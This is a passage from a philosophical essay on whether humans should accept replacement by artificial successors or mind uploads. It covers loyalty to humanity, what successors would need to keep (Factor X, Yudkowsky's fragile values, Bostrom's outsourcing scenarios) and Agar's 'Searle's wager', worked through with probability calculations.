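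Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked. Racists have usually either discriminated without giving a reason or offered false ones, for instance about intelligence. By contrast, people openly support human rights and seem to consider "it's a human being" reason enough. Grau concedes, as Williams did, that this doesn't prove that concern for humans is free of prejudice. It shows that the concern is deeply rooted, but prejudices can be deeply rooted too.

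A better answer is that a preference for humans could justify some choices but not others. Most people think a small nation may keep its language and customs, even if its children would earn more by joining a larger neighbour, but not that it may enslave the neighbour or seize its land. Similarly, a preference for humans could justify continuing to have human children without justifying cruelty to conscious machines. Declining to build successors also wouldn't discriminate against anyone, because they don't exist yet. If they already existed and needed energy that humans wanted to keep, we would have to weigh loyalty to humans against fairness to the successors, and fairness might matter more. Grau claims only that being human can count morally. He leaves open how much, and he allows that a nonhuman could have equal or higher moral status.

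### The choice in reverse

People often prefer things as they are merely because they are used to them. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect this status quo bias, which they called the reversal test. If someone thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction and also bad to change it in the opposite direction, they should explain why the present position is better than those on either side. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias.

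To apply the test here, imagine a planet where artificial creatures have lived happily for ten thousand years. Someone proposes that they stop reproducing so that humans, who age, quarrel and get cancer, can have the planet. Hardly anyone would support this. If it is wrong to replace either group with the other, we seem to be favouring whoever was there first.

Cohen could accept that description, because he favours valuable things that already exist, and this view would protect the artificial planet as well as ours. He therefore has the explanation the test requires, although a critic will say he has only turned the bias into a principle. Panickssery instead explains that she prefers humans because she is one, and that the creatures may prefer their own kind.

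The two explanations differ over what to do with an empty planet that could support either humans or Shiller's creatures, if humanity is safe on Earth. Cohen's argument gives no reason to send humans, because no existing thing would be lost if the creatures went. Someone who would still insist on sending humans is relying on loyalty, or on a belief that human lives are better than Shiller thinks. Someone could consistently send the creatures to the empty planet but refuse to give them the Earth.

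Suppose a harmless mutation is spreading through the population and in ten thousand years will make our descendants as healthy, kind and strange as Shiller's creatures. If we would let it spread, we can't object to replacement by saying that such creatures should never inherit the Earth. Panickssery would accept very gradual change of this kind, which she compares to our evolution from chimps, provided that each generation came from the one before and endorsed the change. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might run the world better than the chimps did, but the chimps would have no descendants.

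### Are the successors our children?

Sutton answers that artificial minds could count as our offspring. If they inherit our knowledge, our stories and some of our concerns, perhaps they would not be replacing humanity. Most people regard an adopted child as fully part of the family, which gives this idea some support. The reader who told Panickssery about his urge to hurt opponents also thought we might create beings we love more than we love humans, though he would want to meet them before accepting them as successors.

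But a shared culture isn't enough to create kinship. Adoptive parents and their child become a family by caring for each other over many years. A conqueror who captured a city's library would inherit its culture in one sense, but nobody would call him a son of the city. A machine that developers train on human writing is in some ways closer to the conqueror than to the adopted child. An artificial child who grew up in a human household, quarrelled with its sisters and sat with its dying grandfather would have a much better claim to be our descendant. So the reply can succeed against objections based on kinship, but that depends on how people and their successors live together.

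Moravec expected artificial minds, his "mind children", to treat us as parents. Rubin, in The New Atlantis, thinks this might not be reassuring, but his main objection concerns the freedom from illness, death and unsatisfied desire that Moravec and others promise. It appeals to us because we fall ill, die and want things we can't have. Beings without such limits might not value that freedom, and we would not be there to enjoy it.

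Rubin also retells a Jewish story in which God lets a pious carter go on being a carter in the world to come, as he had wished. Rubin thinks people who want to leave the human body behind imagine a future that would suit people like themselves, and forget how many other things humans want.

This is a strong objection to Moravec, who recommended immortality to his readers and then admitted that it would be temporary. The immortals would have to replace themselves bit by bit, until their present memories and interests ended up at best in "a dusty archive". The objection is weaker against Shiller, who never says that replacement would benefit us. People can think something worth doing even if they won't benefit from it, as when they plant trees for their grandchildren.

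Rubin could still ask how Shiller knows that the successors' lives would be better. If they differed from us as much as we differ from lemurs, we would have little basis for comparison. But Shiller's creatures fall in love and write novels, so we can roughly compare their lives with ours. Rubin believes that love and courage are inseparable from human finitude, which would make even this comparison misleading. That is plausible for courage, which seems to require having something to lose. But Shiller's designers could give the creatures a limited lifespan and friends who sometimes die, and then it is hard to see why only humans could be brave.

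### A token number of humans

Shiller suggests that we could keep a small human population to preserve the diversity we add to the world. This would largely satisfy Frick, since someone who values a language for its own sake wants it to survive but doesn't need it to have as many speakers as possible. But the community would have to be large and free enough to carry on a culture, or it might resemble Frick's generations that start from scratch.

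Shiller's offer would meet much less of Cohen's concern, because a few villages would not keep most of the particular things that people now cherish, such as their home towns, languages and family lines. It would meet almost none of Panickssery's, since she wants our actual descendants to spread across the planets, and most people alive today would have no descendants in the villages.

Williams's concern about domination would also remain. Rubin mentions predictions that some humans will survive in "zoo-like or reservation settings". The peoples whom settlers confined to reservations survived, but they had wanted more than survival. Shiller rules out force, so the first villagers would have agreed to the arrangement, but their grandchildren would be born into a world that others already owned.

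### How strong a reason?

If these arguments are sound, humans have a reason to refuse replacement, even by successors who are conscious and happier than humans. People can want humanity to continue long after their own deaths, so acting on this reason needn't be selfish, though Shiller suspects it is.

But Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Cohen's bias as non-absolute, and in his own example the replacement statue is only somewhat better. Someone who wouldn't destroy a statue to make a slightly finer one might well destroy it to save a village. Even a weak bias would favour keeping humanity if successors would live only a little better than we do, but Cohen's argument alone probably could not justify refusing successors who would flourish in vast numbers for billions of years. Refusing them would require a strong loyalty like Panickssery's. She doesn't claim that people without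 it are making a mistake, and she agrees that if extinction were nearly inevitable, it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor.

The same arguments count much less against uploading people who choose it. If the woman who has lost her brother survives as her upload, nobody has replaced her. If the upload is someone else, Cohen can explain why an excellent copy would not make up for losing her. She then has a reason to hesitate, but a weaker one if she is already dying. Panickssery says that even uploading her whole family might be fine if she were sure that the simulation had no bugs and that the uploads truly represented them and lived equally real lives. Williams's loyalty would probably extend to uploads, since they would remember human childhoods and have human friends.

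If everyone uploaded, the biological species would end, and some people would mourn childbirth, growing up and growing old. But people with a human past would remain to carry on human projects. The case against replacement would become stronger again if they designed new minds instead of having human children, because the next generation would then consist of artificial successors.

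## Can anyone say what successors would have to keep, and would they keep it?

People who design the next generation instead of giving birth to it have to decide which traits to give it. Shiller assumed that designers could build in any trait that matters, but he left open which traits those are. Other writers have proposed a single human essence, lists of human traits, and a computer program that would choose the traits for us. Even if designers built in everything that matters, successors could later change themselves and lose it.

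### Factor X

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the best-known recent attempt to say what is essential about humans, though he was more worried about drugs and genetic engineering than about computers. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he asked what remains of a person once we set aside everything accidental, such as skin colour, looks, social class and talents. He thought some quality remains that entitles everyone to a minimum of respect, and he called it Factor X.

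Fukuyama described Factor X as reason, language, moral choice, sociability, emotion and consciousness joined in a complex whole, and he refused to identify it with any single trait. He thought the parts depended on one another. People reason partly with their emotions, for example, and feelings such as shame and sympathy help them tell right from wrong.

If he is right, designers can't safely consider traits one at a time. Accidentally damaging love by removing grief would be a typical mistake. But they can't tell from his account which changes would break the whole. The whole can survive without some of its parts, since a man born without a sense of smell is fully human, and so is a woman who can no longer form memories.

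Fukuyama explains this by saying that every human has a genetic endowment that allows them to become a whole human being. By that test, the upload of the grieving woman would lack Factor X because it has no genes, however much it resembled her. The test would exclude the upload by definition, without showing that it had lost anything valuable.

### Does it help if there is no essence?

The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that no trait defines a species the way having 79 protons defines gold. Some humans never learn to speak, for example, so language is not a trait that all humans share. Even if all humans did share a trait that no other animal had, evolution could change that. A species is a lineage, and its members belong to it because of their ancestry.

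In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), the philosopher Edouard Machery proposed a weaker idea, that human nature is the set of traits humans tend to have because of how our species evolved. This fits the biology better, but those traits include envy and a tendency to backache as well as friendship, so the definition doesn't identify which ones are worth keeping.

Successors could lose something that matters even if humans have no essence, though an enthusiast for replacement might conclude otherwise. A feature doesn't have to belong to all humans, and only to humans, for its loss to matter. Pleasure is worth keeping even though dogs feel it too. Similarly, a singer can ruin a folk song even though there is no set of notes that every version must contain.

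If variation is normal, as Hull argues, some of what matters about humanity may lie in the differences between people, which no single mind contains. Designers who made a billion perfect copies of one admirable woman might still lose most of what they wanted to save. And if no sharp line separates humans from other beings, our descendants could change enormously without anyone being able to say when they stopped being human. Hull's argument is also somewhat reassuring, because biology gives us no reason to expect a hidden ingredient that all humans have and every successor would lack.

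Designers could list the traits successors would have to keep, rather than look for one essence. The essay *Technology will destroy human nature* lists traits found in cultures all over the world, including jokes, gossip, hope, hospitality, envy, mourning and music. According to the essay, people will disagree about which are fundamental, but most will probably think at least some are worth keeping.

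These entries are only names, though. A successor could hold a funeral on the right day and wear black without missing the person who died. To build real mourning, a designer would have to know what mourning does in a human mind and what else depends on it.

### Leaving the choice to an algorithm

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss how to choose the traits our successors should keep. They imagine that climate change or an incurable virus is about to make us extinct, and they want robots ready to carry on some of what we value. They don't want robots to replace us if we could survive.

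Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants the robot Klara to learn her sick daughter's manner and attitudes so it can take the girl's place if she dies. Real successors might likewise observe and imitate particular people, whose memories they would receive as stories, pictures, sounds and smells. Other robots would combine average human psychology with selected traits rather than copy a particular person.

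Lavazza and Vilaça expect all successors to share rationality, an aversion to harming others, and a tendency to appreciate everything that humans appreciate. The last covers most of what anyone would worry about losing, but only because Lavazza and Vilaça don't specify what humans appreciate.

They also see that deciding whom to copy would be hard. One could favour artists, who can express a wide range of feelings, or old people, who have had more experiences. Picking some heroes might be fairly easy, but a society also needs a good mix of characters, and one made up of kind, submissive Klaras might not do well. They want the new society to be as free of our present flaws as possible, yet they think imperfection and unpredictability are among the most typical human characteristics.

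They doubt that a vote could settle all this, so they would hand the decision to an "ultimate algorithm", a machine-learning system that the whole world would help supervise. It would choose the basic traits for every robot and which people to replicate. They concede that such systems can pick up biases from their data and designers, so they ask that the algorithm be explainable and fair, and that it perform well on new cases. People could vote on whether to use it.

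But a learning system needs a target. In supervised learning, people provide examples labelled with the right answers, and the system learns to extend the pattern to new cases. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest training their system on general characteristics such as prosocial attitudes and non-violence, so the trainers would already have made part of the choice. If the system explained its decisions, the trainers could check why it had included a trait, but an explanation would be much less help in noticing a trait that both they and the system had overlooked.

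Data about human lives might not contain the answer anyway. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how AI could shape the long-term future, compares three theories of what makes a life go well. In the first, it is good experiences; in the second, it is getting what you want; and the third adds goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today the theories have much the same practical implications, because health, money and education usually help on every count. Their implications would differ once designers could build minds that were blissful but friendless, or that had all their wishes granted and felt almost nothing. Data from human lives would include few cases like these, so an algorithm trained on it would have little evidence about which theory to follow.

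It could still help designers avoid removing love by accident. For instance, it might show whether people who grieve less also tend to love less, which a committee might never think to check. The designers would still have to judge whether keeping love was worth the grief.

### Successors who feel nothing

Lavazza and Vilaça think their robots would probably not be conscious in the way we are, but that a world of such robots would still keep part of its value. The robots could add to knowledge and treat one another well. In the novel, Klara gives up a component she needs because she believes the Sun will then help the girl. The robots might even restart life from chemicals, or steer the evolution of simple organisms towards beings like us.

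Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, points out a stranger possible result. If psychological continuity is enough for survival, and memories and desires can exist without any feeling, then people could survive the extinction of humanity as "AI zombies". Surviving in this way might even be good for us, if knowledge and achievement are good for us even when we don't experience them.

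Erler doesn't find these assumptions convincing. He asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we had to spend the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of what we were doing, even if we wrote or played the piano with extraordinary skill. He has similar doubts about a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, each advancing its own field with nobody aware of any of it.

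His examples are persuasive, and most people would probably not choose to become such a sleepwalker. But Lavazza and Vilaça compare the robots with a world without people. In that comparison, even a doubtful value is some reason to prefer the robots, and the chance that they would bring back conscious life is a stronger one. The argument does not support making unconscious successors while humans could still live instead.

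Erler also worries that preparing successors could divert effort from preventing extinction, though he thinks it fair to want a fallback. He concludes that the reasons for making successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. Consciousness is probably the strongest candidate for something successors would have to keep, but nobody knows how to check for it.

### A future without boredom

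In *Value is Fragile*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2009) argues that successors could keep almost all human values and still produce a future worth almost nothing. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except our dislike of repetition might work out the best experience it could have and then replay it forever. The experience might be full of love and beauty, but most of us would not want the whole future to consist of it.

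Yudkowsky gives two more examples. One mind has all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has helped a friend or found the perfect lover when it has done neither. Another mind makes genuine discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. Yudkowsky isn't sure that this second mind is possible. He claims that more than one such omission could ruin the future, not that every omission would.

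Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind wouldn't necessarily get bored. A mind that never tried anything new would learn very little, but exploring is useful only up to a point. Suppose a man moves to a new town for ten years and cares only about eating the best dinner he can. He should try a lot of restaurants in the first few months, and then go to the best one every night. Most people wouldn't do this, because evolution has given us a taste for novelty itself. A mind that wanted novelty only as a means to something else would give it up once it stopped being useful.

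Forethought uses a simple model to show how one failure could do so much damage. Suppose the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each with a score between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78, but if you multiply them together you get only 0.021. Now suppose there are five factors and each score is random. The average score is still expected to be 0.5, but the expected value of the future is

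(1/2)⁵ ≈ 0.03

and three quarters of such futures are worth less than 0.034.

The model assumes that value works this way and shows what would follow. If we averaged the factors instead of multiplying them, the future with one terrible score would still be worth 78% of the maximum. Human lives suggest a mixture of the two. Someone who gets nothing from music can have a life as good as anyone's, so music does not seem to multiply everything else, though consciousness might. But that person still lives among people who make and love music, so we can learn less from her life about a world in which nobody does.

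The random scores also don't account for designers, who would be trying to get every factor right. Success with one factor might bring success with others, since happy people often have friends.

### Inheriting what nobody listed

Yudkowsky wrote before developers began training AI systems on vast amounts of human writing. Such training might pass on a dislike of repetition and other traits nobody had listed. Lavazza and Vilaça similarly expect the robots they imagine to retain the whole human heritage. This seems to me the best reason to hope that successors could keep more of what matters than our lists include.

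But a mind can know what people care about without caring about it. A con artist who phones an old woman and pretends to be her grandson understands how much she loves him, and exploits it. Training would have to pass on the concern to successors as well as the knowledge. If a successor wrote movingly about mourning, that would be weak evidence that it shared the concern, because a mind with only the knowledge could write the same words.

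Successors that faithfully inherited our values would also inherit our mistakes. Forethought points out that since the beginning of farming, most people have lived in societies with evils such as slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishments, and that often even the victims didn't see these as wrong. Copying human values into a machine in 1700 might have made some of these evils permanent. Yudkowsky partly allows for this, because he also wants successors to inherit "metamorals", roughly the standards people use to criticise and revise their values. But this makes a complete list of what successors should keep harder to write, because it would have to include the ways we find errors in the list.

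Others reply that the future could contain kinds of value that humans have never thought of. Yudkowsky agrees, and says he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share, but he denies that such a galaxy would come about by luck. He thinks valuable things appear because some mind values them and works to produce them, so if nobody's values favour a wonderful future, we shouldn't expect one.

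Yet evolution produced love and curiosity without valuing anything, and it may have done the same elsewhere, perhaps in other social animals that raise their young together. Good values may therefore be more likely to arise than Yudkowsky's argument suggests, at least among evolved creatures, but artificial successors need not have a history of that kind.

A missing value would do the most harm if a single mind controlled the future and pursued its goals as hard as it could. If many successors with different values shared the world, one mind that never got bored might spoil only the part it controlled. But they would probably have to compete, and competition could remove valuable traits they started with.

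### Uploads that hire out their minds

In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. According to *Technology will destroy human nature*, the RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything except multiply, so strands that had lost the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster and took over. After 74 generations, a strand of 4,500 units had shrunk to 220. The essay warns that minds may shed their human traits in the same way once technology removes the constraints that made those traits useful. But people, unlike RNA, might notice and agree to stop.

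Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways this could happen to uploads. He argues that evolution's past record gives us no good reason to trust it with the future, but he doesn't predict either scenario.

In the scenario he calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", some uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Researchers learn to separate the parts of a mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload that rarely does its accounts stops maintaining its own arithmetic skills and rents an arithmetic module when it needs one. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to make its personal decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient, so over time the others outcompete them.

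Eventually there might be an enormously productive economy made up of brilliant modules, with nobody conscious in it. Bostrom says this would in a sense be an uninhabited society. He thinks it would be a disaster because all that wealth would benefit no one. He wouldn't mind machines replacing biological humans if the machines could benefit from the wealth.

He admits that this might not happen. Perhaps modules work well only when they are made for one another, in which case the most efficient unit might still be something like a human mind. It is also unclear at what point, if any, outsourcing would end consciousness. Outsourcing arithmetic alone presumably wouldn't end it, and a large network of modules might have experiences of its own.

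In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but their lives contain little worth having. People evolved a taste for joking, dancing, falling in love and playing games because it helped their ancestors. In a future economy, the minds that multiply fastest might be those that do dull, repetitive work without a break. They would displace what Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who spend some of their effort on activities worth enjoying for their own sake.

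Bostrom explains why this hasn't already happened to us. Most people don't want as many children as possible; if they did, many more would donate sperm and eggs. Children also take many years to grow up. The economy has therefore grown faster than the population, which leaves many people with time and money for fun. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would already be an adult. The population might double every few days or faster, until the average upload earned barely enough to keep running.

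Even a small disadvantage would add up quickly at that speed. Suppose uploads that took time off made 1% fewer copies in each generation than those that never stopped working. Their numbers relative to the others would halve in about 69 generations (0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5), or about seven months with a new generation every three days.

Bostrom thinks we shouldn't rely on jokes and music surviving as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is useless for most purposes, but it proves that the bird is fit enough to carry it. Uploads wouldn't need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly, much as a bank today checks a borrower's accounts instead of judging his wealth by his watch. Displays can also be worthless in themselves. He gives the example of Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, who competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

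Designers might instead make the workers enjoy their work, which would make the second scenario a good future if pleasant experience is all that matters. But someone who also values friendship and variety would see little difference between that future and the mind that replays one experience forever.

Bostrom also considers a future in which the number of eudaemonic agents does not fall, but their share of the world's population and wealth keeps shrinking. He still calls this a disaster, because the other agents would use up resources that could have supported better lives. Frick, who wants humanity to continue but not necessarily to grow, might find it tolerable.

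### A tax on outsourcing

Bostrom thinks it would be hopeless to try to prevent ruthless competitors from ever appearing. Uploads could check their copies for errors, but they would still change as they learned and exchanged modules. Some people alive today would happily give up all their leisure to have more copies of themselves. He proposes instead changing the conditions for success so that minds that keep their own faculties can go on thriving. A government could subsidise these minds and tax outsourcing.

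A country that did this alone would be less productive than its rivals, which would eventually overwhelm it. Bostrom therefore argues that if evolution is heading towards one of these scenarios, only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could prevent it. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone shared and enforced.

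Bostrom acknowledges the danger that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. The lack of a list of what successors would have to keep creates another danger. Before officials can subsidise eudaemonic minds, they have to define them. If their definition left out something important, they would reward minds that lacked it, and no independent society would be left to preserve it or show them what they had missed. Bostrom says a singleton could allow many ways of life, which would make such a mistake less harmful. *Technology will destroy human nature* predicts that every attempt of this kind will fail, but doesn't explain why.

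Bostrom also mentions a more modest precaution, a "safety pact". Before altering your mind, you give someone you trust, perhaps a copy of yourself, the power to undo the change if your earlier self would have disapproved. This could catch a large mistake but would work less well against a long series of tiny changes, unless the overseer always compared the newest version with the original.

### One millionth at a time

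Suppose the grieving woman has uploaded successfully. She gives up one millionth of what she values in exchange for a little more speed or income. The bargain seems a good one, so she does it again. After *n* such trades, the fraction she has left is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000)

This falls to one half when *n* is a million times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 693,000. After a million trades she has 37% left, and after 4.6 million she has 1%. She would lose half of what she valued in about 1,900 years at one trade a day, or in about sixteen months at one a minute.

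The sum assumes that value comes in small pieces that add up. If value is a product, as in Forethought's model, and each trade reduces each of five factors by a millionth, half the value is lost after about 139,000 trades. If one trade removes boredom, Yudkowsky would say that nearly all the value could be lost at once.

The calculation also depends on each trade removing a millionth of what is left. If each trade instead removes a millionth of what she started with, half is gone after 500,000 trades and all of it after a million.

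More importantly, the sum leaves out whatever she gains, so the figure of one half measures how much of her original values remains, not how good her life is. She might spend the extra income on new friends and new kinds of music, and come to value these as much as anything she gave up. Most adults no longer care about much of what they loved at six, and few regret it.

Finally, the sum assumes that she never stops or reverses a trade. She could do either, especially if she kept a record of what she was like at the beginning. But the earlier trades will have changed the woman who makes each later decision. If trade 400,000 took away the last of her grief for her brother, she wouldn't count that as a loss at trade 400,001. She might watch a recording of herself crying at his grave and feel only what most of us feel about a toy we once couldn't sleep without.

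## How should people choose while the essentials are unknown?

The woman who traded away a millionth of her values at a time first had to decide whether to upload, without knowing whether the upload would feel anything. Agar treats this decision as a bet and asks whether a rational person would take it.

### Searle's wager

Agar models the bet on Pascal's wager, the argument that people who doubt God's existence should try to believe anyway, because the reward might be an eternity in paradise. In his own version, which he calls Searle's wager, people bet on whether a computer can be conscious. Kurzweil thinks it can. Searle, relying on the Chinese Room argument, thinks it can't. Agar assumes that uploading destroys the brain, so there are four possible results:

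| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| **You refuse** | You live, with whatever enhancements a biological brain allows, but miss greater ones. | You live, with the same enhancements, and avoid being replaced by an unconscious machine. |
| **You upload** | You live longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect. | You die, and an unconscious machine takes your place. |

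An infinite reward would make even a tiny chance that God exists decisive. The payoffs in this table are finite, so the bettor needs to estimate probabilities. Agar imagines someone who is 80% sure that computers can think. That person is confident enough to argue for the view vigorously, but still gives Searle a 20% chance of being right.

Let *p* be the chance of surviving, *U* the value of the uploaded life and *L* the value of the life she would keep by refusing. If death counts as zero, uploading pays on average only if

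p × U > L, or U > L/p

With an 80% chance of survival, the uploaded life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the life she would keep by not uploading (1/0.8). With an even chance, it has to be worth more than twice as much. In the PhilPapers survey, about twice as many philosophers favoured the view that uploading is death as the view that it is survival. Someone who treated those answers as odds would put the chance of survival at about a third, and would need the uploaded life to be about three times as good.

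Agar argues that a doubt of 20%, or even less, makes uploading irrational. By this arithmetic, a 20% doubt makes it irrational only if the uploaded life would be no more than 25% better than the person's current life. His case therefore depends heavily on showing that the gain would be small.

The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome. In an online discussion of Agar's article, a commenter passed on a warning from the writer Gwern that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies for what would feel like ages. Even a small chance of such an outcome can matter a lot. Suppose uploading has a 79% chance of success, a 20% chance of death, and a 1% chance of an outcome twenty times as bad as her present life is good. The uploaded life would then have to be worth about 1.52 times the life she keeps by declining.

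### When there is little to lose

A dying patient gives up much less. Suppose the woman has six months to live and expects her upload to run for ten years, with each year as good as one of her remaining years. Uploading gives her more expected life if her chance of surviving it is above 5% (0.5/10). If technicians scan her brain only after she has died, she gives up no life, and almost any chance of survival is worth taking unless she fears an outcome worse than death.

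Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for some people with terminal illnesses. He doesn't expect many of them to face the choice, because he thinks medicine will greatly extend human life before anyone can upload. He cites the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who predicts that treatments will one day add years to people's lives faster than the years pass. Agar's argument doesn't depend on de Grey's timetable, only on life extension arriving before uploading. Uploading seems harder because it requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to turn every relevant part of its workings into computation.

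A blog post on the debate, *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), objects that a forecast about the order of events can't help someone who is already facing the choice. By then, the life-extending treatment is either available to her or not, and if it isn't, it doesn't help her that most experts once expected it to come first. The forecast could still help a patient whose doctors can keep her alive for a few more months, since she might use that time to wait for the next treatment.

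### How much better would life be?

Agar thinks the gain is small mainly because people don't value things in proportion to their size. Most people would rather have a one-in-ten chance of $1 million than a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although each is worth $100,000 on average. The first million buys many things they already want, and the next $99 million buys things they want much less.

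He thinks the same is true of enhancement. Someone with a biological brain and a few implants could live much longer, stay healthy, learn languages easily and play better bridge. Uploading might let her think thousands or millions of times faster, but few of her desires require that speed.

Uploading might make things worse by a person's present standards. A vastly greater intellect might make parents stop caring about their children. Agar suspects that parents would be as horrified to learn that this will happen as to learn that they won't be able to protect their children. He also worries that if minds expand through the universe, as Kurzweil hopes, they would lose much of their individuality.

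The philosopher Neil Levy replied to the version of the argument in Agar's book. According to an essay on the exchange from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Levy thinks Agar changes his point of view halfway through. Agar imagines healthy, long-lived people of the future when he describes what people could lose by uploading, but uses the desires of people today when he describes what they could gain. Most of us would prefer a guaranteed £1 million to a 1% chance of £150 million, but a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble. Likewise, people who already have centuries of healthy life may find that only uploading offers anything new.

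Agar anticipated part of this and replied that we can imagine a billionaire's contempt for a mere million, but it can't move us until we are that rich. That may be true of us, but we won't be the ones choosing. Levy is right that the same person should judge both the gains and the losses.

The person might still choose not to upload. Someone with a thousand good years ahead of her has more to lose than we do, and at 80% odds, uploading would have to offer her the equivalent of more than 1,250 good years to be worth the gamble. Whether it would depends on what she still wants, and we know very little about that.

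Levy also argues that it can make sense to invest in uploading now, even if nobody wants it yet, just as a man in his early fifties might learn bridge because he expects to enjoy it when he retires. Agar replies that the man can understand the life he is preparing for, which is still a human one. But investing in research commits nobody to uploading, and the investor only needs to think that someone might want the option, so the comparison is better than Agar allows.

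### How much risk is too much?

In his book, Agar wrote that if there is room for rational disagreement, we shouldn't treat the chance that Searle is right as zero, and added, "This is all that the Wager requires." In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objected that a rule against every action that might cause death can't guide anyone, because too many actions might. IEET's account of Levy's argument gives the example of crossing the road. It also mentions the brain implants that Agar accepts, which might end consciousness if Agar is wrong about how the brain is organised.

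Agar conceded in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012) that the risk of death has to be large enough to matter, not merely greater than zero. He had already written in the article with the 80% example that a tiny chance of Searle's being right might not be enough. Agar and Levy therefore disagree mainly about the size of the risk, which Levy thinks is lower than Agar recognises.

Agar supports a substantial figure by appealing to epistemic modesty. If people who know the relevant facts as well as you do and have no ulterior motive still disagree with you, you should seriously consider that they may be right. He also asks readers to imagine an all-knowing being that offers them a bet on their philosophical beliefs, in which they win a little money if the beliefs are true and die if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that reality is entirely physical, but he would refuse to take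 that bet on it.

*Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* objects that this restates the wager instead of supporting it. Refusing the bet also doesn't show that a person has serious doubts, because the prize is small. Someone who was 99.9% sure of a belief would be foolish to risk her life on it for ten dollars, but she might reasonably take the same risk for another fifty years of life.

Modesty is a reason not to be 99.9% sure about machine consciousness, since informed people disagree and no experiment has settled the matter, but it doesn't determine what probability to assign instead. Agar also doubts that the question will be settled soon. Even with modern tools for studying the brain, philosophers still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, while ancient Greek physics is only of historical interest. He allows that a superintelligent mind might solve the problem, but people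 would have to decide about uploading before they became that intelligent.

### Ten features at 95%

Agar's table has only two possibilities, so an upload that survives keeps everything. But the woman might keep her consciousness and lose her sense of humour or her love for her brother. Suppose a human life has ten essential features, losing any one of them would ruin the result, and each has a 95% chance of surviving. If the chances are independent, the chance that all ten survive is

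0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A surgeon could truthfully tell a patient that each of ten features was very likely to survive, yet there would be a 40% chance of losing at least one. For a 95% chance of keeping all ten, each would need about a 99.5% chance of surviving.

The chances are probably not independent, because features depend on the same parts of the brain and the same philosophical assumptions. A scan that missed dopamine could damage her memory, motivation and enjoyment of music together. If no computer can be conscious, she loses pleasure, grief and the taste of coffee all at once. Agar similarly says that doubts about physicalism should make us less confident that machines can think.

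If each of the ten features has a 95% chance of surviving, all ten are more likely to survive when their failures share a cause. If the features always survived or failed together, the chance of keeping all ten would be 95%. If no two ever failed together, it would be only 50%, because each would add 5% to the risk of losing at least one. For a case in between, suppose there is a 4% chance of a shared error that destroys everything, and that otherwise each feature has about a 1% chance of failing independently. Each feature still survives 95% of the time, and all ten survive about 86% of the time.

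But shared causes also make total failure much more likely. She would lose all ten features about once in 25 attempts with the shared error, compared with about once in ten trillion if the risks were independent. If she could bear losing one feature but not all of them, she might reasonably prefer the independent risks, even though they leave her less likely to come through unchanged.

Nobody knows whether there are ten essential features or a hundred, so the calculation can't establish the real risk of uploading. Combining enough uncertain claims can also make almost any conclusion look improbable, a problem that *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* calls "dwindling probabilities". But the calculation does show that the whole person can be unlikely to survive uploading even when each essential feature is likely to.

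Testing would improve some of these odds more than others. Suppose engineers tested nine features, such as memory and colour vision, until each had a 99.9% chance of surviving, but had no way to test for consciousness, which stayed at 95%. The chance of keeping all ten would then be about 94%. Even perfecting the other nine would raise it by less than one percentage point.

### When everyone takes the same bet

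Suppose a million people upload, each accepting a 20% risk of death. If the danger comes from faulty scans that happen at random, about 200,000 of them will die. If it comes from the possibility that Searle is right, either all of them will die or none will. Each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same in both cases, but only in the second could everyone be lost at once.

That would be a terrible disaster if a million people had uploaded. If everyone on Earth had, it would also end humanity, and nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Someone who cares only about the average number of lives lost has no reason to distinguish the two kinds of risk, but someone who agrees with Frick that humanity is valuable for its own sake has a strong reason to avoid the shared one.

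Using several methods would reduce some shared risks. Suppose ten equal groups each use a different scanner and program, and each pair has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw. There is a 40% chance that at least one group will die, but almost no chance that all ten will. If everyone used one of these methods, there would be a 5% chance that everyone would die.

If no computer can be conscious, though, all ten methods fail. Using different designs protects people against engineers' mistakes, but only keeping their living brains protects them against a mistaken theory that all the engineers share.

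Many teams designing artificial successors independently could also leave out the same thing if they all relied on the same list of human traits or the same measure of well-being.

### The value of waiting

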